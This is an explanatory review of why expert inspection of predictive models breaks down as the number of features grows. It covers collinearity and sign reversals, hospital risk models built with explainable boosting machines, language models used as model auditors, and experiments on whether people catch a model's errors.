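# Checking the logic of models with very many features

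## What it means to check a model's logic, and why many inputs defeat the check

A predictive model is a rule that turns measurements into an estimate of something unknown, such as the price of a house or a patient's risk of a heart attack. Each measurement is called a feature, or input, and the estimate is called the prediction. The simplest common type is the linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results. A fitting procedure chooses the coefficients whose predictions come closest to the known outcomes of past cases.

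Take a model of house prices with five features:

price = 50,000 + 2,000 × floor area (m²) + 10,000 × bathrooms + 15,000 × garage − 1,000 × age (years) − 3,000 × distance to the centre (km)

The garage counts as 1 if the house has one and 0 if it doesn't. For a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres, 5 km from the centre, with two bathrooms and a garage, the model gives 250,000.

An estate agent can check this model in a few minutes without touching the data. She first checks the signs and finds that space, bathrooms and a garage raise the price, while age and distance lower it, as she would expect. She then checks the sizes, taking the units into account, since 3,000 per kilometre is the same as 3 per metre. A coefficient of 2,000 per square metre is plausible if buyers in her town pay about that much for the extra space. Finally, she looks for missing features and notices that the formula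 leaves out flooding and the state of the roof, both of which she would want. This is intuition-based validation, which means judging a model by whether each part of its logic agrees with what a knowledgeable person expects.

About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use a model of roughly this size, PREDICT, which estimates a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease from 12 features and three interaction terms (terms that let the effect of one feature, such as age, depend on another, such as diabetes). In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) wrote out what every feature does and sorted the 12 features into four clusters that a clinician would recognise, such as demographics and treatment effects. Each extra year of age, for example, raises the estimated risk by about 7 to 8 per cent. A doctor can check all of this against what she knows about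 cardiovascular disease.

Such a check combines two questions that need separate answers. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. A model is sound if its logic holds for the use people put it to, and not only in the data it learned from. "A garage adds 15,000" is a faithful account of the formula above. But suppose that in the town that supplied the data, only the houses on high ground have garages, and the low streets flood. The coefficient then mostly measures the value of being safe from floods. The model will still price that town's houses well, but building a garage on a low street will not add 15,000 to a house's price. Merry and colleagues make the same distinction for their own method: "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong."

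### Too much to read

An expert can't judge each coefficient on its own. Whether 10,000 per bathroom is reasonable depends on whether floor area is also in the formula, because big houses have more bathrooms. So the expert has to consider pairs of features. The time needed to read single coefficients grows in proportion to their number, but the number of pairs grows faster, since *p* features have *p*(*p* − 1)/2 pairs. Five features have 10 pairs and PREDICT's 12 have 66. A model with 10,000 features has 49,995,000 pairs, which would take about 19 months to check nonstop at one second each, and about 167 billion triples. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) note in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that a complete breakdown of a model into the separate effects of features and all their interactions has on the order of 2^*p* parts. That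 is 32 parts for five features and a number with 3,011 digits for 10,000, so in practice analysts look at single features and a selection of pairs.

Linear models are often considered readable whatever their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still treats them as transparent on the grounds that the size and sign of each weight directly indicate a feature's contribution. Lipton questioned this earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). His strictest notion of transparency is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the coefficients and step through every calculation in reasonable time. People differ on what counts as reasonable, but only within limits, and nobody could work through a large enough linear model in that time. He concluded that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a linear model with enough features can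 be less transparent than a compact neural network (a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums).

Arithmetic supports Lipton's point. A network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, so working out a prediction by hand takes 336 multiplications and a little more, compared with 10,000 multiplications for the 10,000-feature linear model. The network is still hard to understand, since nobody can say what its individual weights stand for. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for the property that every part of a model has an intuitive meaning. The estate agent relied on this property. A large linear model appears to keep it because each coefficient still has a plain reading, but that reading is often wrong.

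### Overlapping features turn signs round

Suppose the true rule for a house's price is *y* = 2*a* − *b*, where *y* is the price, *a* is the floor area and *b* is the number of rooms. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average, so *a* and *b* both have variance 1. Suppose also that the correlation between *a* and *b* is 0.9, since large houses tend to have many rooms. The minus sign makes sense because, of two houses with the same area, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms.

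Now someone looks at rooms and prices alone. A house with one more unit of *b* has, on average, 0.9 more units of *a*. The extra area changes its price by 2 × 0.9 and the extra room count changes it by −1, so the slope of price on *b* alone is +0.8, although the coefficient of *b* in the true rule is −1. An agent who has noticed that houses with more rooms cost more is right, because area and rooms usually rise together in the houses she sees. But the coefficient compares houses of equal area, so she would damage a correct model if she removed the −1 as an obvious mistake.

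The general formula, which Wu (2021), in *Explanation of multicollinearity using the decomposition theorem of ordinary linear regression models*, derives and draws as a parallelogram, is

slope of feature *i* alone = β*ᵢ* + Σ β*ⱼ* × *b*(*j* on *i*), summed over every other feature *j*,

where the β's are the coefficients in the full model and *b*(*j* on *i*) is the slope that links feature *j* to feature *i*. With two features the sum has a single term and the agent can learn to allow for it. With 10,000 features it has 9,999. If each of them contributes 0.0001 in the same direction, far too little for anyone to notice, together they come to about 1, enough to cancel a coefficient of −1. Strong correlation between features, or collinearity, is thus the dramatic case, but a great many weak overlaps can do the same.

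Collecting more data doesn't necessarily remove a reversal. Wu distinguishes reversals caused by an unlucky sample, which a larger sample tends to remove, from reversals that exist in the population itself. The one above exists in the population, so data on a million houses would only estimate the −1 more precisely.

The "right" sign for a feature also depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since the people most at risk may be the most likely to get the vaccine. Economists met the problem on a larger scale when they tried to explain why some countries grow faster than others. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, recall an analysis of 67 candidate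 features that drew on nearly 89 million regressions. Of the 18 strongest features, half changed sign in more than 2 per cent of the draws. That is a small share for any single feature, but these were the strongest candidates in a field that had argued about them for years, and 67 features is a small number by current standards.

### Odd signs turn up by chance

Coefficients are estimated from finite samples, so noise can flip the sign of a small one, and more easily when features overlap. When *a* and *b* have a correlation of 0.9, only 19 per cent of the variance in *b* is independent of *a*, and the fitting procedure can use only that part to estimate the separate effect of *b*. The standard error of the coefficient is then about 2.3 times what it would be if the features didn't overlap.

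Hu and Yang simulated how correlation between features affects the signs of a fitted model's coefficients. They drew samples from a linear rule with two features, both with a true coefficient of +0.2, and counted how often the fitted model got both signs right. With 20 cases per sample, it got both right in 73 per cent of samples when the correlation was 0.1, but in only 40 per cent when it was 0.9. At the higher correlation, increasing the number of cases to 30 raised the figure only to 49 per cent, while keeping 20 cases but increasing the true coefficients to 0.5 raised it to 79 per cent. These figures are rough because each rests on 100 samples, and 20 cases is very few. With large datasets, a model is far more likely to get the sign of any individual feature right.

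The number of features also matters. Suppose noise gives each coefficient an independent 1 per cent chance of having the wrong sign. A five-feature model then has about a 5 per cent chance of showing any wrong signs, so someone who finds one has good reason to suspect a defect. A model with 10,000 features will show about 100 wrong signs even if it is useful, so finding one is no longer a good reason to reject it. If a real fault, such as a data-entry error at one hospital, makes 30 more features look odd, the expert faces a list of about 130 oddities with no way to tell which 30 come from the fault. The list will also include every coefficient that is correct but looks wrong because its feature overlaps with others.

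Statisticians know the same problem from significance tests. Molnar and colleagues give the example of 50 features, none of which matters. If each is tested at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one looks important is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. In their simulation, with two real features and up to 998 of pure noise, it kept the number of false findings low and still detected both real features. However, the correction also makes tests more likely to miss weaker real effects. An expert who worries only about glaringly odd signs makes the same trade-off and will miss real but modest faults.

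Someone who wants a particular answer can also exploit chance. Hu and Yang prove that a large and varied enough pool of extra features will almost certainly contain one that, when added to the model, reverses the signs one wants reversed, leaves the others alone and makes the result statistically significant. In the simulated setting with 20 cases and a correlation of 0.9, they searched through columns of random numbers. Whenever the original signs were right, the search found a column that produced the desired signs, and about 6 per cent of the columns would have done so. Larger samples made this much harder. Hu and Yang focus on deliberate manipulation, but they note that ordinary exploration of a dataset can have the same effect without any bad intent. In validation, therefore, signs that all look right are weak evidence for a model if its builder had thousands of features to choose from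 and knew which signs the reviewers would expect.

### Combinations that nobody has seen

An expert's expectations come from cases they have seen or read about. Those cases cover the possible inputs fairly well when a model has few features, but they can't when it has many. Forty yes-or-no features allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, more than a hundred for every person alive.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use geometry to make a stronger point. They treat each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The convex hull of the known cases is the set of all their weighted averages, so a new case inside it is a blend of old ones. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d*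 grows, a new case almost certainly falls inside the hull if the dataset has more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* cases, and almost certainly outside if it has fewer. The theorem describes the limit as *d* grows, but as a rough guide, 100 dimensions would require about 11 trillion cases.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains in an appendix that this happens because nearly all the volume in high dimensions lies close to the boundary. The outermost 5 per cent of a ball's radius holds 14 per cent of its volume in three dimensions and over 99 per cent in a hundred. Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network that describes each photograph with 512 numbers, and checked how many new photographs fell inside the hull of a million old ones. The share was 90 per cent using 10 of the 512 numbers, 26 per cent using 20, and 1 per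 cent using 30.

Models with many features can still work well on new cases. Balestriero and colleagues note that image models perform very well while almost always operating outside the hull, so being outside it is a poor predictor of error. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the distance by which test images fall outside as "significant yet limited". Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the framing in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He compressed the internal activity of image networks and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve their accuracy. Most test cases lay inside the hull in that compressed space, and closeness to training cases was more closely related to accuracy than being inside the hull was.

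The disagreement is largely about which space to measure in. Real cases may well lie near a thin, curved surface within the huge space of possible combinations, and a model that handles only cases near that surface can do well. The geometry is therefore much less of a problem for the model than for the person who reads its coefficients. To judge a coefficient, she has to imagine one feature changing while thousands of others stay fixed, which usually takes her off the surface, to cases like a house with forty rooms and the floor area of a flat. She has never seen such a house and the model's data doesn't include one, so she has no basis for her expectation about it.

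### Grouping features, and other substitutes

Merry and colleagues propose a criterion for when a large model still counts as explained. They break the model into parts and require a claim about what each part does, with evidence that the claim is true. They require the same for each step at which parts combine. The parts of a linear model are easy to explain, because one can read off how much each feature contributes per unit. Explaining how the parts combine is harder in a regression with 10,000 features. One could state that all 10,000 effects add up, which is correct but tells the reader only that the model is linear. One could instead combine related features into groups, such as blood pressure and cholesterol into a cardiovascular cluster, and then combine the groups into the whole model, with a testable claim at every level. This works only if meaningful groups exist, and they may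 not when software has generated the features.

The criterion is explicitly presented as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, so a model that fails it might be explainable in some other way. The audience decides what evidence to accept and whether they have understood. The criterion also concerns only faithfulness. But it sensibly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a large regression is transparent because it is a regression.

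Most practical work uses a computed summary instead of the coefficients. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its share of a prediction or of the model's performance. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the predictions of a complex one, either everywhere or near a single case. Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs systematically and measures how much of the change in the output each input causes.

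These methods can run on models far too large to read, but Molnar and colleagues warn that applying them feature by feature to a high-dimensional dataset produces explanations that are also too large for a person to take in. Their example is the PhoneStudy, a dataset with 1,821 features of smartphone behaviour for predicting people's personalities. The features overlapped and their individual effects were small or non-linear, so a list of 1,821 scores would have been little use. Researchers instead scored whole groups of features, such as music listening or app use, and found that app use and overall phone use together were usually enough for the prediction task. Group scores are easier to read, but they don't restore the estate agent's check of signs, because they measure only how much a group matters. Molnar and colleagues concede that the question of how a group influences the prediction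 remains almost unanswered.

A model can be unsound even when a summary of it is good. In another example, Molnar and colleagues generated 20 features of pure noise and an outcome unrelated to any of them, then fitted a flexible model to a small sample. An attribution method correctly gave clearly non-zero scores to the features the model relied on. The researchers then scrambled each feature in turn on held-out data, meaning cases not used to build the model, and measured how much accuracy fell. It did not fall for any of the 20 features, because the model had no predictive accuracy on those cases to begin with.

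## Hospital risk models inspected by doctors, from 46 inputs to 3,956

The estate agent could check her formula because it was a sum and she could judge one part at a time. An additive model keeps the sum but gives each feature a curve instead of a single coefficient, so that risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. It can also include terms for pairs of features. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted two such models to hospital data. The general form is

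g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[*y*] is the probability of that outcome, and g converts a probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each *fⱼ* is a curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a surface for two features, which software can draw as a heat map. In both hospital datasets about one patient in ten had the outcome, so the baseline is near −2.2. If one term contributes +1 for a patient who is average in every other respect, her risk rises from 10 to about 23 per cent.

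The curves come from a procedure called gradient boosting. The program fits a tiny decision tree (a few yes-or-no splits) to one feature, adds its output to the model as a small correction, and fits the next feature's tree to the errors that remain. After the last feature, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle many times. Because each tree uses a single feature, the program can sum all of a feature's trees into one curve, as *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) explains. It then shifts the curve so that its average over the training cases is zero. The program also repeats the fit on different subsamples and averages the results, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes. Caruana and colleagues used the spread between the repeats to draw error bars. After fitting the single-feature curves, the program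 ranks all possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best as pair terms. The open-source version of this method is called the explainable boosting machine.

A reader can work out a prediction by finding the patient's value on each graph and adding up the heights. The sum is exact, whereas a model that isn't additive needs a separate attribution method to divide up its predictions. Setting a term's graph to zero everywhere deletes the term without changing the average score, because every graph averages zero.

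### Pneumonia: 46 features

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained several kinds of model to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The project chose logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds, even though neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

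The reason came from another model, which was less accurate but produced readable rules. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors on the project said that this was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital relying on a model that rated them as low risk might send them home without that treatment.

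The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct it by changing one coefficient. The neural network had almost certainly learned this too, and the team knew of possible repairs, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. But they had no way to find out what else it had learned. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

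Caruana and colleagues returned to the data two decades later with an additive model. They had 14,199 patients and 46 features, and the program kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, for a total of 56 terms. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the unreadable models. One graph showed asthma lowering the risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended further investigation. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91 per cent of patients had a recorded value of 0, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero.

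Reading the terms works at this size, and it found real problems that accuracy figures would have missed. The asthma term would improve the model's score on held-out patients from the same hospitals, because those patients received the same care. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under current care should keep the term, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not.

The problem with the asthma term is clearer than how to fix it. Deleting the term makes the model treat asthma patients as average, although doctors consider them to be at higher risk. Someone who redraws the graph has to decide how high to set it, and the data give little basis for this choice because they include few asthma patients who went without prompt care. Caruana advises against removing the asthma variable from the data before fitting. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features,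 so they could take over part of its effect, and there would be no asthma graph in which to see the problem. Because of this overlap, deleting the graph after fitting may also leave part of the effect in the model.

The graphs show risk jumping slightly at age 67 and again at 86, and neither jump has an agreed explanation. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first, and that the second may reflect either a change in how doctors treat people over 85 or an artefact of the model. They propose retraining on other samples, or on different subsamples, to see whether the jump at 86 persists. However, subsamples of the same data are a weak test. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained three neural networks on resamples of one simulated group of patients, and all three showed interactions absent from the rule that generated the data.

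### Intensive care in Münster: 1,423 features cut to 85 terms

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes how doctors inspected a larger model term by term. The model was meant to predict which patients leaving intensive care at the University Hospital Münster would need to return or would die within three days. The data covered 15,589 stays and 169 variables. For a variable measured over time, such as blood pressure, the researchers computed the median, spread, minimum, maximum and trend over three time windows, which turned one variable into 15 features. In total there were 1,423 features.

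Because 1,423 graphs were too many to read, the researchers first had a program select the most important terms, measuring importance as the average absolute value of a term's score across patients. This left 80 single-feature terms and five pairs. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed all 85 together. They had agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem: a term could reproduce a disparity in health care, reflect an artefact of how the hospital collected its data, contradict medical knowledge, or be impossible to interpret.

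The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per term. The team found problems in 33 terms and removed 18. They marked 17 as uninterpretable, 13 as contrary to medical knowledge and eight as artefacts, with some terms in more than one category. By subtraction, seven of the 13 that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model. The team found something wrong with most terms, so they removed a term only if the problem was clear and affected many patients. They expected another team to set a different threshold.

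The best find was that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured partial thromboplastin time, which is how long blood takes to clot. The change showed up in the histograms beside the graphs. The curves fitted to older data were therefore useless for new patients, so the team removed all five. An expert with local knowledge can find this kind of fault, which a general rule about signs would miss.

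The team found no terms that reproduced disparities in care, but this is weak evidence that the model had none. Sex was an available feature, but the automatic selection had dropped it, so the doctors had no graph of it to inspect. Other features may still carry some of the same information. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the selection may have removed important confounders (features that would have explained a misleading pattern) before any doctor could look for them.

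The five pair terms were the most important of all 85 terms, and the team removed all five as uninterpretable. One combined a patient's age with the spread of base excess, a measure of acidity in the blood, over three days. The doctors could see what the heat map showed but couldn't work out what it meant for a patient, because medical training doesn't help with interpreting the spread of base excess. Caruana and colleagues had argued that pair terms are intelligible because one can draw them as heat maps, and *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) repeats the claim. The claim holds better for familiar combinations. In the pneumonia model, the map of age and cancer showed the highest risk among the youngest cancer patients, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

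The team's comments on their own reasoning are more worrying than the number of bad terms. They noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. When they didn't understand a term, they found it harder to justify removing it and were more inclined to trust that the model had found something useful. The check was therefore weakest where the doctors had the least independent knowledge. These are three people's impressions of one model, and controlled experiments have since examined such behaviour more strictly. But they had no reason to exaggerate their own faults, and the asthma explanation also began as a plausible story told in a meeting.

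The inspection had no clear effect on accuracy. The model's AUC on held-out stays rose from 0.646 with all 85 terms to 0.680 with the 67 that survived, which Hegselmann and colleagues take as a sign that the model generalises better. But the gain seems to come from dropping the five pairs, because the model with only the 80 single-feature terms had already reached 0.681. Removing 13 single-feature terms barely changed the AUC. On another measure, better suited to rare outcomes, the score fell from 0.130 to 0.119, well within the variation between repeats.

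### Thirty-day readmission: 3,956 features

Caruana and colleagues' second model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They fitted it to data on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 features that include test results, drugs, summaries of doctors' notes and earlier hospital stays. The model has 4,456 terms, so about 500 are pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.783, about the same as the best black-box model's, and the curves without the pairs reached 0.780.

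Reading the whole model would take a long time. The figures below are calculated from Münster's rate of 85 terms in four hours, assuming that rate stays the same.

| Terms to read | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | 56 | 2.6 |
| Münster model after selection | 85 | 4 |
| One curve for every Münster feature | 1,423 | 67 |
| Readmission model | 4,456 | 210 |
| All possible pairs of the 3,956 features | 7,822,990 | 368,000 |

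A team could spend 210 hours, a little over five working weeks, reviewing a model used in decisions about hundreds of thousands of patients. Checking every possible pair of inputs would take 368,000 hours, or 42 years without a break. The model contains only 500 of those pairs, but a program chose them, so no person has reviewed the ones it left out.

Caruana and colleagues instead examined the six terms that most raised the predicted risk for each of three patients. The first patient had a predicted risk of 93 per cent. Four of the six terms counted inpatient visits in total and in the last 12, six and three months. The others were large doses of amoxicillin and verapamil, from which the researchers inferred a stubborn infection and probable heart disease. The second patient had nearly the same risk, and all six terms were drugs that suggested intensive chemotherapy. The third had an ordinary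 risk of about 9 per cent.

The six displayed scores for the first patient add up to 1.49. Moving from the baseline rate of 8.9 per cent to the predicted 93 per cent requires a rise of about 4.9 in log-odds, so the six terms account for less than a third of it. The same is true of the second patient. Since the list is in descending order, no other term can contribute more than the sixth, and it would take at least 19 more terms to make up the rest. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction.

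The third patient shows how easily people form a story anyway. Her six terms add up to only 0.20, and her predicted risk is slightly below the baseline, so other terms must cancel them out. The researchers still describe her as a typical patient whose cancers respond well to treatment, and they interpret the feature "malignant adenomatous neoplasm" as a benign tumour.

### What a ranking by importance can hide

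Caruana and colleagues respond to the problem of size by arguing that often a few terms matter a great deal, a moderate number matter somewhat and most matter very little, so experts can start at the top of a sorted list. They say that fewer than 100 terms are often relevant to any single patient. This is a fair answer for someone who wants to understand a typical prediction, although the Münster team would still need almost five hours to review 100 terms. Whether it helps someone find another misleading term like the asthma one depends on how the list is sorted.

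Suppose a condition affects one patient in 1,000, and the model wrongly lowers their score by 2. A patient whose risk should be 30 per cent then gets a predicted risk of about 5.5 per cent and may be sent home. This term has an importance of about 0.004 by Münster's measure, which is the average size of a term's score. A harmless feature ranks above it, with an importance of 0.05, if half of all patients have the feature and it changes the score by only 0.1. Sorting by the loss of AUC when a term is removed also ranks the dangerous term low, because it affects so few patients.

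Caruana and colleagues also suggest a third measure, the largest contribution that a term makes for any patient, and recommend combining several measures. This third measure would rank the dangerous term close to the top, but it would also rank many curves highly because of extreme values at their far ends, where there are few patients and the estimates are noisy. Error bars help to identify these noisy estimates, but the term for a rare condition has wide error bars too.

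Looking at individual patients isn't a reliable substitute. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, its term shows up only when someone examines a patient who has it, and a reviewer would need about 3,000 randomly chosen patients for a 95 per cent chance of including one. Even then, the reviewer could miss a term that lowers risk, as the asthma term did, because the three patients' lists showed the terms that raised risk most. The asthma term would have been at the bottom of an asthma patient's list, thousands of places below the six that the researchers displayed. Reading each list from both ends would fix this with little extra work.

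Overlapping features also hide problems by splitting them across several terms. The five clotting-time terms in Münster ranked 9th, 15th, 41st, 46th and 54th. Together they had 6.1 per cent of the total importance, more than any other single term, but a team that checked only the top ten terms would have seen just one of them.

Methods that produce smaller models leave reviewers less to read, but reviewers don't see the features that were left out. *Stagewise Adaptive Boosting* (2026) modifies boosting so that it uses fewer features than the standard procedure. One of its tests uses 10,000 measurements from mass spectrometry, with only 200 training cases. Before fitting the model, the researchers kept only the 1,000 features most strongly correlated with the outcome. This screen tests each feature separately, so it can discard a useful one for the same reason that signs flipped in the house-price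 example. If the true rule is *y* = 2*a* − 1.8*b* and the correlation between *a* and *b* is 0.9, the slope of *y* on *b* alone is 2 × 0.9 − 1.8 = 0. The screen would discard *b*, although its coefficient is almost as large in magnitude as that of *a*.

### Language models as readers of the graphs

If people can't read 4,456 graphs, a language model might be able to. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) tried this with the pneumonia data in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*. They wrote each graph as a list of intervals and scores and gave the graphs one at a time to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 summarised each graph and noted anything odd, then combined its notes into a ranked list of surprises. They had to work graph by graph because the whole model came to 43,592 tokens (word fragments), more than GPT-4 could take in at once.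 Current models could take in far more, but working graph by graph would also suit a much larger additive model.

GPT-4 listed heart rate, blood pressure, albumin, band cells, creatinine and sodium. Some of these were useful, such as albumin, which had impossible negative values. GPT-4 left out asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease, the terms a hospital would most need to know about.

GPT-4 also misread a graph, and Lengerich and colleagues called its answer correct. They asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, and GPT-4 answered 57.2 per cent. It had converted the height of the age graph, 0.29, into a probability without adding the baseline. About 11 per cent of the patients in these data died, so with every other term at its average, the correct figure is about 14 per cent. An additive model is easy to read only for someone who remembers that each graph's value is added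 to the baseline and the other terms.

In a separate test, the older GPT-3.5 listed five surprising effects in a pneumonia model without being shown the model. GPT-4 declined. Lengerich and colleagues warn that language models may have been trained on papers about well-known datasets, and may repeat that material instead of describing the model they are given.

They did not check whether the surprises were real. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on problems with known answers. They trained eight models on patients from a large stroke trial, using 25 features, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. Two of the eight were explainable boosting machines. Astra was given no graphs and could only run calculations that sent invented patient data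 to a model and returned the predictions. It audited each model three times and was not told which ones had flaws.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A short script found all 24, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for, while Astra had to design its own search. At least with 25 features, the main obstacle is therefore now sorting through the other problems Astra reports, rather than reading the model. Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, about 11 per audit, and 60 per cent of them failed the check. Most of those were real steps in the model's curves that were too small to matter, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. If the number of reports grew in proportion to the features, an audit of the readmission model would produce about 1,800 for someone to sort. Astra's simplified models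 of what it had found were very faithful, but they had a median of 128 terms, which people would need six hours to read at Münster's pace.

Clearing a healthy model seems harder than finding a planted flaw. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small eight-input neural networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a specialist's attention. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but it cleared only two of five healthy ones when it was not forced to answer. A hospital that wants to approve a model needs the ability to clear healthy models at least as much as the ability to find flaws.

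Liu and Yang also tested 601 unexpected relationships that Astra had found in the eight clean models on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11 per cent held up, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. When they kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, the figure rose to 33 per cent, about the same as for a conventional regression scan. They conclude that someone must check reported problems against the model and reported discoveries against data. Both checks remove noise, but the asthma term would have passed them, because it was in the model and would have held in new patients at the same hospitals. The doctors recognised the danger because they knew how those hospitals treated people with asthma, which the 46 features did not record.

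## Experiments on whether people can spot a model's mistakes

The Münster doctors suspected that they trusted curves they couldn't explain, but they had no comparison group to confirm it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested a similar suspicion in four experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers randomly assigned how much of the model each person could see, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

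The apartments were on Manhattan's Upper West Side, and participants always saw the same eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One version of the model used only two of them:

price = −260,000 + 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × floor area (square feet)

The other version kept these numbers and added terms for the remaining six features. Both explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments on which the two versions then agreed. Two groups of participants saw each version, one with the coefficients and one with only the prediction. A fifth group had no model. Because the predictions for these apartments were identical, any difference between the first four groups on them had to come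 from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the sale price after each one, then valued 12 more without feedback. For each of the 12, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The first ten of these were ordinary, but the last two exposed a weakness in the formula, which adds $350,000 per bathroom however small the apartment is. The eleventh was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms in 750 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list figures that put its sale price at $649,000. The twelfth, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, was invented and so has no true price. Both versions of the model valued it at $1.5 million, which the sale price of the eleventh suggests is far too high.

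### Easier to predict, harder to correct

The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants.

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Gap between own estimate and the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
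| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients were worse at it than people who saw none.

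Understanding the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The researchers expected participants to stay closer to the visible two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed either model. The model's average error on these ten apartments, calculated from the published predictions, was about $180,000, and every group that adjusted its predictions had a larger average error. Those groups still did far better than the people who had no model.

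The most surprising result was that participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected less of its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. They valued it at about $1.43 million on average, roughly $70,000 below the model's price, while those who couldn't see the coefficients valued it at about $1.3 million, nearly $200,000 below. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected visible coefficients to help. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, and again found that visible coefficients made people worse at correcting the model's mistake.

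The effect is modest, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, calculated from the test statistics. At the larger size, in about 60 per cent of random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the coefficients would correct the model less. People who didn't see the coefficients weren't good at catching the error either, since $1.3 million is twice what the real two-bathroom apartment of similar size had sold for. On that real apartment, people with no model came closer to the sale price than people with one, and among those with a model, the people who saw the coefficients were further off.

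On ordinary apartments, where the model was reliable, people who saw its coefficients deviated from its predictions slightly more than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in the first experiment and a weaker one in the second. Showing people the coefficients thus seems to have slightly worsened their judgment of how closely to follow the model, both on these apartments and on those where it made mistakes.

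### Overload, anchoring and a warning

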